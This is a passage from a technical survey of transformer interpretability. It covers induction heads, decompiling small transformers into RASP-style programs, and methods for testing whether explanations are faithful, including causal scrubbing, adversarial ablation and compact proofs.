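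Shlegeris is right about the mathematics, and Olah doesn't dispute it. The tables and the softmax together determine every output of a one-layer model, but the tables aren't a list of rules that a reader can apply one at a time. It is less certain how much this matters for models trained on real text. Participants in a Redwood research programme tested the approximation, and Shlegeris described the fit as fair but not excellent. In 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still listed competition through the softmax as a problem that would remain even if every irrelevant weight were removed.

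Adhikari looked for behaviour beyond skip-trigrams in a trained one-layer model. The input was two different names followed by a repeat of one of them, and the model had to output the other. It had six names in its vocabulary and a residual stream of eight dimensions. With one head, it gave each of the two names a probability of about one half, but with two heads it was always right. One head mostly added the sum of the two names, and the other mostly added the correct name minus the incorrect one, so the incorrect name roughly cancelled out.

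Adhikari presents the task as one that skip-trigrams can't solve. But if the heads can use positions, one could copy the first two names and another could subtract the third, which requires no competition for attention. A version trained without position information can't use this method but reached about 70% accuracy, so it is better evidence that trained heads use competition.

### Three ways to combine heads

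A second-layer head computes its query, key and value from a stream that already contains the first layer's output, so an earlier head can influence it in three ways:

- In Q-composition, the earlier head's output changes the query, and so what the later head looks for.
- In K-composition, it changes the key, and so which queries a position will match.
- In V-composition, it changes the value, and so what the later head moves once it attends to a position.

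Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition leaves its attention pattern unchanged and produces a virtual attention head. Without composition, a two-layer model would be a one-layer model with more heads.

Elhage and colleagues measured how much a second-layer head g uses a first-layer head h by multiplying their matrices. For K-composition the measure is

‖W_QKᵍ W_OVʰ‖ / (‖W_QKᵍ‖ · ‖W_OVʰ‖)

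where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For Q-composition, the transpose of W_QKᵍ takes the place of W_QKᵍ, and for V-composition W_OVᵍ does. If g reads only directions that h never writes to, the ratio is zero. Two unrelated heads in a stream of 768 dimensions score about 0.036 by chance, and the published figures subtract this chance level. The ratio can reach 1 only if a single direction carries everything. Two heads that make equal use of the same 64 directions score 0.125.

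Judging by the ratios, the only significant composition in the two-layer model they analysed seemed to be K-composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and a few second-layer heads. All the other heads appeared to work alone, as further collections of skip-trigrams.

This picture was partly the result of a software bug, which Olah later described in a published correction. To save time, the team's code reordered products of matrices. AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, but their Frobenius norms can differ. As a result, the code measured how much a second-layer head builds its query from the same directions that the first-layer head writes to. This measure detects induction heads well, but it filtered out other kinds of composition.

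The corrected figure still shows the strong link to the previous-token head, but the model contains more composition than the original figure showed. Two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* describes a similar circuit in another two-layer attention-only model, where an induction head uses a head that averages roughly the last four or five tokens. This helps the model continue repeated sequences of two to five tokens.

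### Induction heads

"Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has already appeared in the text and the current token is a later "urs", an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the logit for "ley". If the current token hasn't appeared before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does almost nothing.

The second-layer head has to find "ley" by the token that came before it. A previous-token head in the first layer makes this possible by adding information about the preceding token to the stream at every position, so the stream at "ley" also records that "urs" came before. The second-layer head computes its keys from this record and its query from the current token. If W_QKᵍ gives a high score whenever the recorded token and the current token are the same, the head attends to the position after the current token's earlier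 occurrence. Its OV circuit then copies the token there.

Written as a table over tokens, the part of the score that matters is

score(i, j) = (W_Eᵀ W_QKᵍ W_OVʰ W_E)[t_i, t_(j−1)]

where h is the previous-token head and g the induction head. An ordinary QK table compares the current token with the token at position j. Here the comparison is with the token one place earlier.

In the text "A B C D A", the induction head might give a score of 5 to a match and 0 to everything else.

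| Position | Token | Token recorded by the previous-token head | Score from the final A | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | D | C | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | A | D | 0 | 0.007 |

The attention to B is e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 0.97. If full attention to a token would raise its logit by 4, the head adds 3.90 to the logit for B, 0.05 to the logit for A (which occurs twice), and 0.03 to each of the logits for C and D. If the vocabulary contains only these four tokens and nothing else contributes to the logits, the softmax gives B a probability of about 0.94. The loss on this prediction is 0.06 nats, compared with 1.39 for a uniform guess.

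A real model needs larger numbers. In a text of 2,048 tokens, a score of 5 would put only about 7% of the attention on B, and getting back to 97% would take a score of about 11. With 50,000 possible next tokens, the gain would have to be about 14 instead of 4 for the head alone to give B the same probability. In practice, the direct path and the other heads also contribute.

The procedure is the same for any tokens A and B. A copying head in a one-layer model repeats a token only where it is likely to come next based on the training data. An induction head can repeat a pair of tokens that never occurred together in training, because it relies on the pair having appeared earlier in the text. This algorithm led Elhage and colleagues to compare two-layer models to computer programs.

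Attention patterns alone show that the induction head attends to the right token, but not why it does so or that the previous-token head supplies its keys. Methods that estimate importance from gradients can also miss this link between the heads, because gradients measure the effect of very small changes. When the induction head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, a small change to the key there makes almost no difference.

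Some models may produce the same behaviour through Q-composition instead. If the residual stream contains position vectors, as in GPT-2, a first-layer head can find where the current token occurred before, and a second-layer head can then attend to the next position. The 2021 models cannot do this because they keep positions out of the residual stream.

### Why one layer is not enough

To perform induction, the final A must attend to B in "A B C D A" and to C in "A C B D A". In a one-layer model, the attention score between A and B depends only on these two tokens and their positions, not on what came before B. Position can help if repetitions always occur at the same distance, but in ordinary text they don't. A one-layer model can imitate induction in special cases, such as the name split into "R" and "alph", because the token it has to find already indicates what should come next.

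Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this limitation into a theorem. Their version of the task asks, at every position, for the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. (There are several variants, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to constructing transformers by hand, points out.) They prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the task for texts of length n only if

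(number of heads) × (embedding dimension) × (bits of precision)

grows at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can do it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of n.

In the proof, Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, whose position only he knows. If Alice can send just one message, it must contain at least k bits. Now suppose they share a one-layer transformer that solves the induction task. They write a text in which each of Alice's bits follows a marker chosen by Bob. He chooses a question mark for the bit he wants and a zero for each of the others, and the text ends with another question mark. The correct prediction is then the bit Bob wants.

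A head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all earlier tokens, so Alice and Bob can each compute the part that comes from their own tokens. For each head, Alice needs to send only her average and its total weight, which Bob combines with his own. The length of her message is proportional to the product above. The message must contain at least k bits, so the product must grow with the length of the text.

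For models of realistic size, the theorem is less restrictive than it sounds. With 12 heads, 64 value entries per head and 16 bits of precision, the product is 12,288, more than the bound requires for a text of 2,048 tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the one-layer models of 2021 had no induction heads. A better explanation is that each of their attention scores depends on a single pair of tokens. There is also some evidence from experiments cited by Sanford and colleagues, in which Bietti and colleagues found it difficult to train one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers.

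*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can also implement induction heads that match the last k tokens instead of only one, for any k.

### Testing the mechanism

Elhage and colleagues first recognised induction heads by their attention on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. One well-known paragraph is weak evidence, so they tried what they considered the hardest test, a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. Such a sequence doesn't resemble normal text, so knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. The heads still attended to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one. This strongly supports the description of what the heads do, but a different mechanism could in principle produce the same behaviour.

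The second test therefore examined the weights. If the proposed mechanism is right, an induction head's OV circuit must copy, and the table that compares the current token with the previous-token head's record must give high scores to identical tokens. Both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues plotted all the heads by these two measures, and the induction heads clustered in the corner where both were most positive. They had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition, so they considered whether the result was circular. But strong K-composition could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, so the result is evidence for the mechanism, although eigenvalues are an imperfect measure of copying.

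Other small models have the same parts. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied a 3-million-parameter attention-only model with two layers of eight heads each. It has two previous-token heads and two induction heads, which had formed by step 17,500 of 50,000 training steps. Three more models, trained from different random starting points, developed very similarly. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces the same two-step circuit in a trained two-layer transformer that also has MLP layers.

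But the simple account is incomplete. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a stricter test by Redwood Research on another two-layer model with eight heads per layer. The researchers chose tokens after which induction often helps. When they replaced the outputs of the two induction heads with outputs computed on a different text, the loss on these tokens rose from 0.160 to 0.213. They then restored only the information that the simple account treats as relevant: the current token for the query, the previous token for the key and the attended token for the value. This recovered 35% of the increase in loss. Restricting only the value in this way recovered 90%, only the key 79% and only the query 51%.

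Much of the missing information lies in nearby tokens. The heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as with "D" and "urs" in a second "Dursley". The researchers let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens and included the average contribution of the other first-layer heads, which brought the figure to 76%. Accounting for three first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token raised it to 86%. The trained heads do detect and continue repetitions, but the two-part mechanism simplifies how they do it.

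### Virtual attention heads and the remaining terms

These tests cover only a few heads. Adding back longer and longer paths gives a rough ranking of the other terms in the two-layer model. Paths through a single head mattered more than virtual attention heads, and when Elhage and colleagues divided the single-head paths by layer, they found that the second-layer heads were the ones to focus on.

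This ranking understates the importance of the previous-token head. The procedure freezes the attention patterns, so the induction heads still attend to the right places even when it removes everything the first layer wrote. It measures how much a head contributes to the logits directly or through V-composition. Measuring Q- or K-composition would require a variant that lets the patterns change.

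Elhage and colleagues suspected, for several reasons, that virtual attention heads matter more in larger models. The number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers. Virtual heads can also express attention patterns that would be awkward for one head. If one head attends to the start of the current clause and another to the subject of a clause, a combination of such heads might attend to the subject of the previous clause. An ordinary head can also be too large for a small job, because it has one attention pattern and 64 dimensions for moving information, far more than it needs to convey whether a text is in the past or present tense.

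So far, small models provide little evidence for this. The 2021 team often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, perhaps because pairs of previous-token heads already have the same effect. But in Adhikari's two-layer model with one head per layer, the second head used the first mainly through its queries and keys.

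## Extracting a program automatically

Elhage and colleagues worked out the induction mechanism by hand, starting from attention patterns they noticed in a few heads. Doing this for every head of every model would take far too long. A method that extracts programs automatically needs a language to write them in, with operations that a transformer can carry out. Six months before the Anthropic paper, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) had proposed such a language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), in *Thinking Like Transformers*.

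### Select, aggregate and elementwise operations

Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each position in the text. A program starts with two variables, the tokens and their positions (0, 1, 2 and so on), and computes others from these.

Elementwise operations act on each position separately, as an MLP layer does. For example, adding 1 to the positions of a three-token text, which are 0, 1, 2, gives 1, 2, 3.

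A program moves information between positions with two operations, select and aggregate, which together correspond to an attention head. Select compares a query at each position with a key at every position and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as being equal. For each position, aggregate then averages the values of another sequence at the marked positions. To reverse "hey", a program selects for each position the one equally far from the other end and aggregates the tokens, which gives "yeh". To find what fraction of a text consists of the letter "a", it selects every position and averages a sequence that has a 1 for each "a" and a 0 elsewhere.

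RASP leaves out what a transformer can't do. A program can't repeat a step as often as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another depends only on the values at those two positions. These restrictions let Weiss and colleagues work out from a program how many layers and heads are enough to run it. They did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, since nobody can write one in other programming languages either.

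### Two easier problems

Turning a program into a transformer is easier than the reverse. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) describes a compiler that does it automatically. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of every other variable. It then turns select operations into QK matrices, aggregate operations into OV matrices and elementwise operations into MLP layers. For example, a program that computes the fraction of x's so far becomes a model with a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the running fraction.

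Researchers know the correct explanation of a compiled model in advance, so they can use the model to test interpretability tools. But compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. They have no layer normalisation, and their variables share directions only if someone compresses the model afterwards, as Lindner and colleagues did to study superposition. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* describes an attempt to recover RASP code from weights, using random programs and their compiled versions as examples. Success on compiled models would not show that the method works on trained weights.

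Another approach is to design the transformer so that it can be converted into a program after training. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained a modified transformer with gradient descent, then automatically converted it into a discrete, readable program. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), these models have trouble with long inputs and with finding short programs. The method also doesn't show what ordinary transformers learn.

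### Translating an ordinary transformer

Huang and colleagues take small GPT-2-type transformers trained in the usual way, translate each one into D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), and then simplify the translation.

The main difference from RASP is that selection is a matter of degree. A D-RASP select operation doesn't mark pairs of positions as true or false but gives each pair a score,

score(i, j) = v_q(i)ᵀ A v_k(j)

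where v_q and v_k are the query and key variables and A is a table of numbers. Aggregate adds up the scores from one or more select operations, applies a softmax over the positions up to the current one, and averages a variable with the resulting weights. A further operation, project, multiplies a variable by a table to produce logits. The two starting variables are the token and the position, each written as a vector with a single 1 in it. When both variables in a select operation are tokens, A is the head's QK table. When project reads tokens that one head has aggregated, its table is that head's OV circuit.

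Huang and colleagues prove that any GPT-2-style transformer with linear layer normalisation has a D-RASP program that computes exactly the same outputs. The proof expands the transformer into paths, layer by layer, and gives each path its own variable. At each layer, the residual stream equals a sum of these variables, each multiplied by a fixed matrix. An MLP layer becomes an elementwise operation that takes all the variables so far as input and outputs a new variable, from which later paths start. The translation therefore includes the MLP layers but does not show what they compute.

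For one layer with one head, the program has 13 lines:

- four select operations, one for each pairing of token or position as query with token or position as key
- two aggregate operations, one for tokens and one for positions
- one elementwise operation for the MLP layer
- five project operations, one for each variable
- a final softmax

The program's length grows very quickly with depth. If there are v variables before a layer, each head in that layer needs v² select lines, one for every pair of variables, and v aggregate lines. With H heads, the number of variables then rises to (1 + H)v. The published line counts also include one MLP function per variable, which doubles the number of variables. In a model with four heads per layer, the number of variables grows from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 over four layers. The full program for that model has 16,201,616 lines, 16 million of which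 are select operations in the last layer. A one-layer model with four heads needs only 56 lines.

### Pruning and substitution

To avoid writing out the long program, Huang and colleagues first prune connections between whole components, such as the connection from one head's output to a later head's query. Removing one connection removes every path that runs through it. They then expand the surviving connections into separate paths and prune those. Finally, they prune individual pairs of query and key variables.

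Each connection has a gate. The training objective for the gates penalises both the number of open connections and the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and the pruned model. Where a gate closes, a learned constant vector replaces the missing signal. The same training replaces the division by σ in each layer normalisation with multiplication by a learned constant. The model's weights don't change, whereas Baroni and colleagues had to fine-tune their model when they removed normalisation.

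The next step makes the remaining parts readable by replacing them with simple patterns from a library. For tables, the library includes "same token", "one position earlier", "every third position" and "the start of the text". For MLP functions, it includes one pattern that copies the input unchanged and another that keeps only the input's largest entry. A replacement stays if the program still agrees well enough with the model. When no pattern fits a table, further training pushes its entries towards zero and towards whole numbers. When none fits an MLP function, a person has to work out what it does from samples of its inputs and outputs.

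Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program and the original model make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. If they differ on even one token of a copied string, the whole string counts as a mismatch. Huang and colleagues count a model as decompiled if some program reaches 90% match accuracy, and they keep the shortest such program. They say they chose the 90% threshold by common sense.

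### Programs that came out

One task was to name the most frequent letter in a string. The 56-line and 16,201,616-line translations both shrank to the same three lines. The first line averages all the tokens so far, which gives the frequency of each letter. The second line uses these frequencies as logits, ignoring special tokens, and the third applies the softmax.

Copying a string in which no token repeats takes seven lines. In simplified notation, the program from a two-layer model with one head per layer is:

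```
1  s1 = select(query = position, key = position, one place earlier)
2  a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
3  s2 = select(query = token, key = a1, same token)
4  a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
5  logits1 = project(a2, same token)
6  logits2 = constant
7  prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Suppose the input is a start marker, the tokens 1 3 4 2 and a separator, and the model has already copied 1 and 3. Lines 1 and 2 store at each position the token that came just before it, so the position of the 4 stores a 3. Line 3 compares the current token, 3, with these stored tokens and finds that position. Line 4 fetches the token there, which is 4, and line 5 raises its logit.

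The two ends of the copy need special treatment. At the separator, the table in line 3 matches the token that followed the start marker, so the copy begins with 1. After the final 2, it matches the separator's position, because the separator came right after the original 2. Line 5 then favours no ordinary token, so the constant in line 6, which favours the end marker, determines the output.

Lines 1 to 4 implement the induction mechanism. The pipeline found it without anyone specifying which heads to look at, and library patterns fit all the select and project tables except the constant. The program agreed with the model on 92% of inputs after pruning and on 94% after substitution.

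The bracket program relies heavily on an MLP layer. In its task, "a" is an opening bracket and "b" a closing one, brackets may nest at most four deep, and the model has to indicate which tokens may come next. The program has four lines. The first averages all the tokens so far, the second applies an elementwise function to that average, the third outputs the result as logits, and the fourth marks as allowed each token whose logit is positive.

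| Text after the start marker | Share of a | Share of b | Share of start marker | Logit for a | Logit for b | Logit for the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 83.4 | −32.7 | 79.6 |
| a a b | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 32.9 | 10.3 | −12.5 |
| a a a a | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | −9.6 | 6.2 | −9.1 |
| seven a's and three b's | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.09 | −6.3 | 6.5 | −9.2 |

The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share corresponds to a count of one, and the function can use it to convert the other shares into counts. An "a" is allowed if the share of a's exceeds the share of b's by less than four times the start marker's share, which means fewer than four brackets are open. A "b" is allowed if there are more a's than b's, and the text may end if the two are equal. The program never checks whether a "b" came too early, and it doesn't need to, because all the inputs are correctly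 nested.

No library pattern matched the function in the second line, so Huang and colleagues inferred its rule from sample inputs and outputs like those in the table. These samples support the rule well but don't prove it. The models for depths two and twelve are messier. Some of their heads give unequal weight to a's and b's, and later lines have to compensate.

Some extracted programs differ from what a person would write. The sorting program that Lindner and colleagues compiled counts how many numbers are smaller than each one to find its place in the sorted list, then uses a second attention layer to move all the numbers into place at once. The trained model has only one layer and uses a method suited to writing the sorted list one number at a time. Its attention head gives more weight to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and its MLP layer selects the one with the most weight.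 With the input 10 15 4 9, for example, it writes 10 after 9.

### Readable programs and longer inputs

The experiments also tested a conjecture about length generalisation, a model's ability to handle inputs longer than those in its training data. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that transformers generalise in this way on tasks that have a short RASP program, but had not established whether the trained models contain such programs.

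Huang and colleagues trained models of one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. For each task they chose the model that generalised best. The programs had to match the models on inputs of up to 150 tokens.

| Type of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
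| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The eight successful algorithmic tasks include sorting, counting and several kinds of copying. The three tasks where no model generalised were copying strings with repeated tokens, binary addition, and parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is even). A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as the correctly nested brackets above.

Decompilation failed for five formal languages on which the models generalised well, because replacing layer normalisation with a linear map changed the models' answers too much. One of the five was the bracket language of depth three. The method worked for depths two, four and twelve, so the failure at depth three probably has more to do with what that particular model learned than with the difficulty of the task.

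The comparison puts models that don't generalise at a disadvantage, because their programs also had to reproduce their errors on long inputs. To check this, Huang and colleagues took six models that were almost perfect up to length 50 but did badly on inputs of more than 100 tokens, and required the programs to match them only on the shorter inputs. Three of the six could then be decompiled. For the other three, linearising the normalisation still left almost no agreement, so the method finds no readable program for how these models solve the training inputs.

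Generalisation and decompilability are also less closely linked when the choice of model plays no part. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random starting points. On the task of copying strings without repeated pairs of tokens, all ten models generalised, but only seven could be decompiled. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none generalised under the chosen settings, yet two could be decompiled. On most other tasks the two counts were equal or nearly so. Models that generalise are more likely to be decompilable, but neither property guarantees the other.

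### What the method does not cover

All these models encode absolute positions, as GPT-2 does. Huang and colleagues chose this design because the theory of length generalisation is most developed for it. The translation would need a different form for models that use rotary encoding.

The tasks are synthetic, with vocabularies of at most about 150 ordinary tokens. A reader can view a table of that size as an image, but a table for a language model's full vocabulary would be readable only if a simple pattern fit it.

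The library patterns are hand-made, and many operations don't match any of them. In the published programs, patterns replaced 34% of select operations, 30% of project operations and 19% of MLP operations. A person has to interpret the rest by reading tables and samples. Substitution can also make a program less accurate. It lowered the match from 92% to 80% for one of the interleaved-majority models and from 94% to 86% for one of the counting models, both below the threshold for success. However, the average match across all the decompiled models stayed at 95%.

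Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model can be described by a short program, because its training data cover so much, including grammar and facts about the world. They find it more plausible that language models contain separate short programs for particular tasks, and they cite induction heads as a sign of this. They have not tried the method on a language model.

### Comparing models without writing the program

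After pruning, the ten models trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different sets of connections, but all ten gave the same program. A program doesn't depend on which head or layer carries out a step, so it can show that two models work alike even when their circuits look different. A program can also change during training, as it did in a model trained to copy strings without repeated pairs of tokens. After 3,300 training steps, the program matched two tokens separately and added the scores. By the end of training, it used an MLP layer to first combine three tokens into one variable. The model's accuracy was almost the same at both points, so outputs alone would not have revealed the change.

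Two models can be compared by extracting a program from each, but only if the extraction succeeds. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require extracting a program. They make variants of each model by altering parts that play no role in the task, which should leave the model's method unchanged. They then take two variants of the first model and one of the second, and measure how close their internal representations are by how well a linear map converts one variant's into another's. If both models use the same method, the two variants of the first model should be the closer pair only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score falls to 0 if variants of the same model are always closer.

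To calibrate the test, they wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. For each program they generated 100 transformers with different architectures and weights. Transformers built from the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the test clearly separates the two strategies and detects the partial similarity among the sorting programs.

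Sun and Toneva also applied it to pretrained language models, on the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share a different one. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Sun and Toneva found the Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters to be equivalent, and concluded that interpreting the smaller one would be enough.

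That would be a useful shortcut for large models, but the evidence is weaker than in the calibration. Models of one family share their training data as well as their method, and the shared data alone could make their representations more alike. Two of the smaller Pythia models also scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not establish why. To make the variants, they also had to know which parts of each model belong to the circuit, so someone had already done much of the work of interpreting the larger model.

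## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

An extracted program can give the same output as a model on nearly every input and still compute it differently. An explanation is faithful if it matches what happens inside the model. Researchers mostly test this by changing parts of the model and comparing the results with what the explanation predicts. Some of these tests rule out far more wrong explanations than others, as a small invented circuit can show.

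Suppose a model has to close a quotation with the mark that opened it, either single or double. Its score is the logit of the double mark minus that of the single mark, so it writes a double mark when the score is positive. Three heads contribute to the score.

| | Text opened with a double mark | Text opened with a single mark |
|---|---|---|
| Opener head | +6 | +2 |
| Offset head | −4 | −4 |
| Length head | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
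| Score | +3 or +1 | −1 or −3 |

The length head's output depends only on the length of the text. It is +3 for the one text in a thousand that is unusually long. If that text opened with a single mark, the score is 2 − 4 + 3 = +1 and the model closes it with the wrong mark. Both marks are equally common, so the model's accuracy is 99.95%.

The explanation to be tested is that the opener head supplies the information about the opening mark, and that what the other two heads output on a particular text doesn't matter. This is nearly true, but the long texts are an exception.

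### Comparing outputs

The weakest test compares only the explanation's answers with the model's. The explanation predicts the correct mark every time, which matches the model on 99.95% of texts. But on texts without nested quotations, a model that counts the double marks so far and writes another whenever the count is odd would give the same answers, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish the two explanations. Huang and colleagues used match accuracy, which also compares outputs.

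Networks trained on the same task and data can learn different algorithms. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes research on networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Some used an algorithm known as Clock and others used one known as Pizza, and changing a model's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel and combined their outputs by voting.

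### Replacing a part's output

Ablation looks inside the model, but its result depends on what replaces the missing output. The usual choices are zero, the part's average output, and its output on another text picked at random (resampling). In the quotation model they give these accuracies:

| Head replaced | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opener head | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Offset head | 50% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
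| Length head | 100% | 100% | 99.95% |

Setting the offset head to zero makes every score positive, so the model always writes a double mark. Someone who tried only this ablation might conclude that the head detects the opening mark, although its output never varies. Mean ablation avoids this mistake but hides the errors on long texts, because it removes the variation that causes them.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling because researchers who call a part unimportant usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model would work without it. Resampling keeps the part's usual range of outputs and breaks only their connection to the current text.

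Activation patching uses a chosen text instead of a random one. In this example, two texts have the same length and differ only in the opening mark. Copying the opener head's output from the double-mark text into the run on the single-mark text raises the score by 4 and flips the answer. Copying the output of either other head changes nothing. The difference between these two texts therefore reaches the answer through the opener head, but the experiment doesn't show how that head finds the mark. It also can't reveal the length head's role, because the texts are equally long.

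### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and says which part of the model carries out each step. The procedure then works backwards from the output to the input, making every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is right.

For the quotation model, the test replaces the opener head's output with its output on a random text that opened with the same mark. It replaces the outputs of the offset and length heads with their outputs on any random text. Accuracy stays at about 99.95%, so the explanation passes. An explanation in which the offset head carried the information about the opening mark would fail, because the test could then take the opener head's output from texts with the wrong mark.

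But the test checks only which texts an explanation treats as interchangeable. A wrong explanation, in which the opener head gives its higher output for single marks, would group the texts the same way and also pass. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. Because the replacements are random, a rare failure such as the one on long texts also barely affects the average. When the test does detect a gap, it can guide improvements to the explanation, as it did with the simple account of induction heads.

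### Letting an adversary choose

An adversary can pick the replacement that does the most damage. If the length head's output is always replaced with +3, the model is wrong on every text with a single mark, and accuracy falls to 50%. This exposes the flaw that all the tests above missed or obscured. It also overstates the flaw, since the length head never outputs +3 on a short text.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched for circuits in small image classifiers by replacing parts with zeros or averages for as long as the outputs stayed close to the original. They then used verification software to check whether each circuit's outputs stayed close for every value the removed parts could take when the input varied within a small range. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits passed, depending on the dataset and the type of ablation. When the software checked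 every removal during the search, all the resulting circuits passed and were about as small, but finding one took between 3 and 90 minutes instead of less than a second.

An adversary may fail to find a damaging value that exists, so ruling such values out takes a proof. In the quotation model, the opener and offset heads together contribute +2 or −2. If the weights showed that the length head's output always lies between −2 and +2, this would prove the model right on every text without running it. But the output can reach +3, so this argument guarantees correct answers only on the 50% of texts with double marks. Also knowing that +3 occurs only in long texts, and how common those are, raises the guarantee to 99.95% of texts.

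### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the link between understanding a trained model and proving claims about its performance. They trained 151 attention-only transformers, each with one layer and one head, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

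Their mechanism is easy to read from the QK and OV tables. The attention score hardly depends on the current token and rises by about 1.24 each time the attended number increases by 1. A number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. If the two largest numbers are 20 and 21 and the others are much smaller, 21 gets about 77% of the attention. The head copies what it attends to, and the direct path and position terms contribute little.

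A proof in this work is a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy from the weights, together with an argument that the bound is valid for any weights. The length of the proof is measured by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The simplest program runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the model works.

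A much shorter proof uses the split into QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path. Because a head's output is a weighted average, the model is right on an input with several different smaller numbers if it is right on the related inputs that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The number of cases to check therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Even shorter proofs avoid going through all these triples by bounding the parts of the calculation separately and assuming that their worst cases occur together.

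| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder bounds on sums | 34.9% | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ |

The last column estimates how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is right. Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer of these unexplained dimensions.

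The last two rows differ in how they bound a sum such as f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising f and g separately is quick, but it lets y take one value in f and another in g, which can't happen. If g depends mainly on y, adding its average over z to f leaves only a small remainder to minimise separately. Interpreting the model shows which quantities barely vary, and therefore where this helps.

Understanding the model shortens a proof because it shows which cases need no separate check. It tightens the bound because a proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, and a better explanation leaves out less. Some of the proofs treat the QK table as a single pattern based on the size of the attended number. At the same proof length, these proofs gave tighter bounds for models whose tables were closer to a single pattern, although the correlation was moderate.

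The main obstacle was small errors that add up. Simplifying the finished QK table causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that make up the table, and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel in practice, which would make the problem worse in models with many layers.

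### Later proofs

Researchers can also use the method to decide between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine permutations of five objects. Earlier researchers had explained such networks in two ways, one being that each neuron sorts the permutations into classes called cosets. Wu and colleagues proposed a more detailed explanation and built an idealised network from it. They then counted the inputs on which the idealised network's lead for the correct answer was larger than the greatest possible difference between its outputs and those of the real network.

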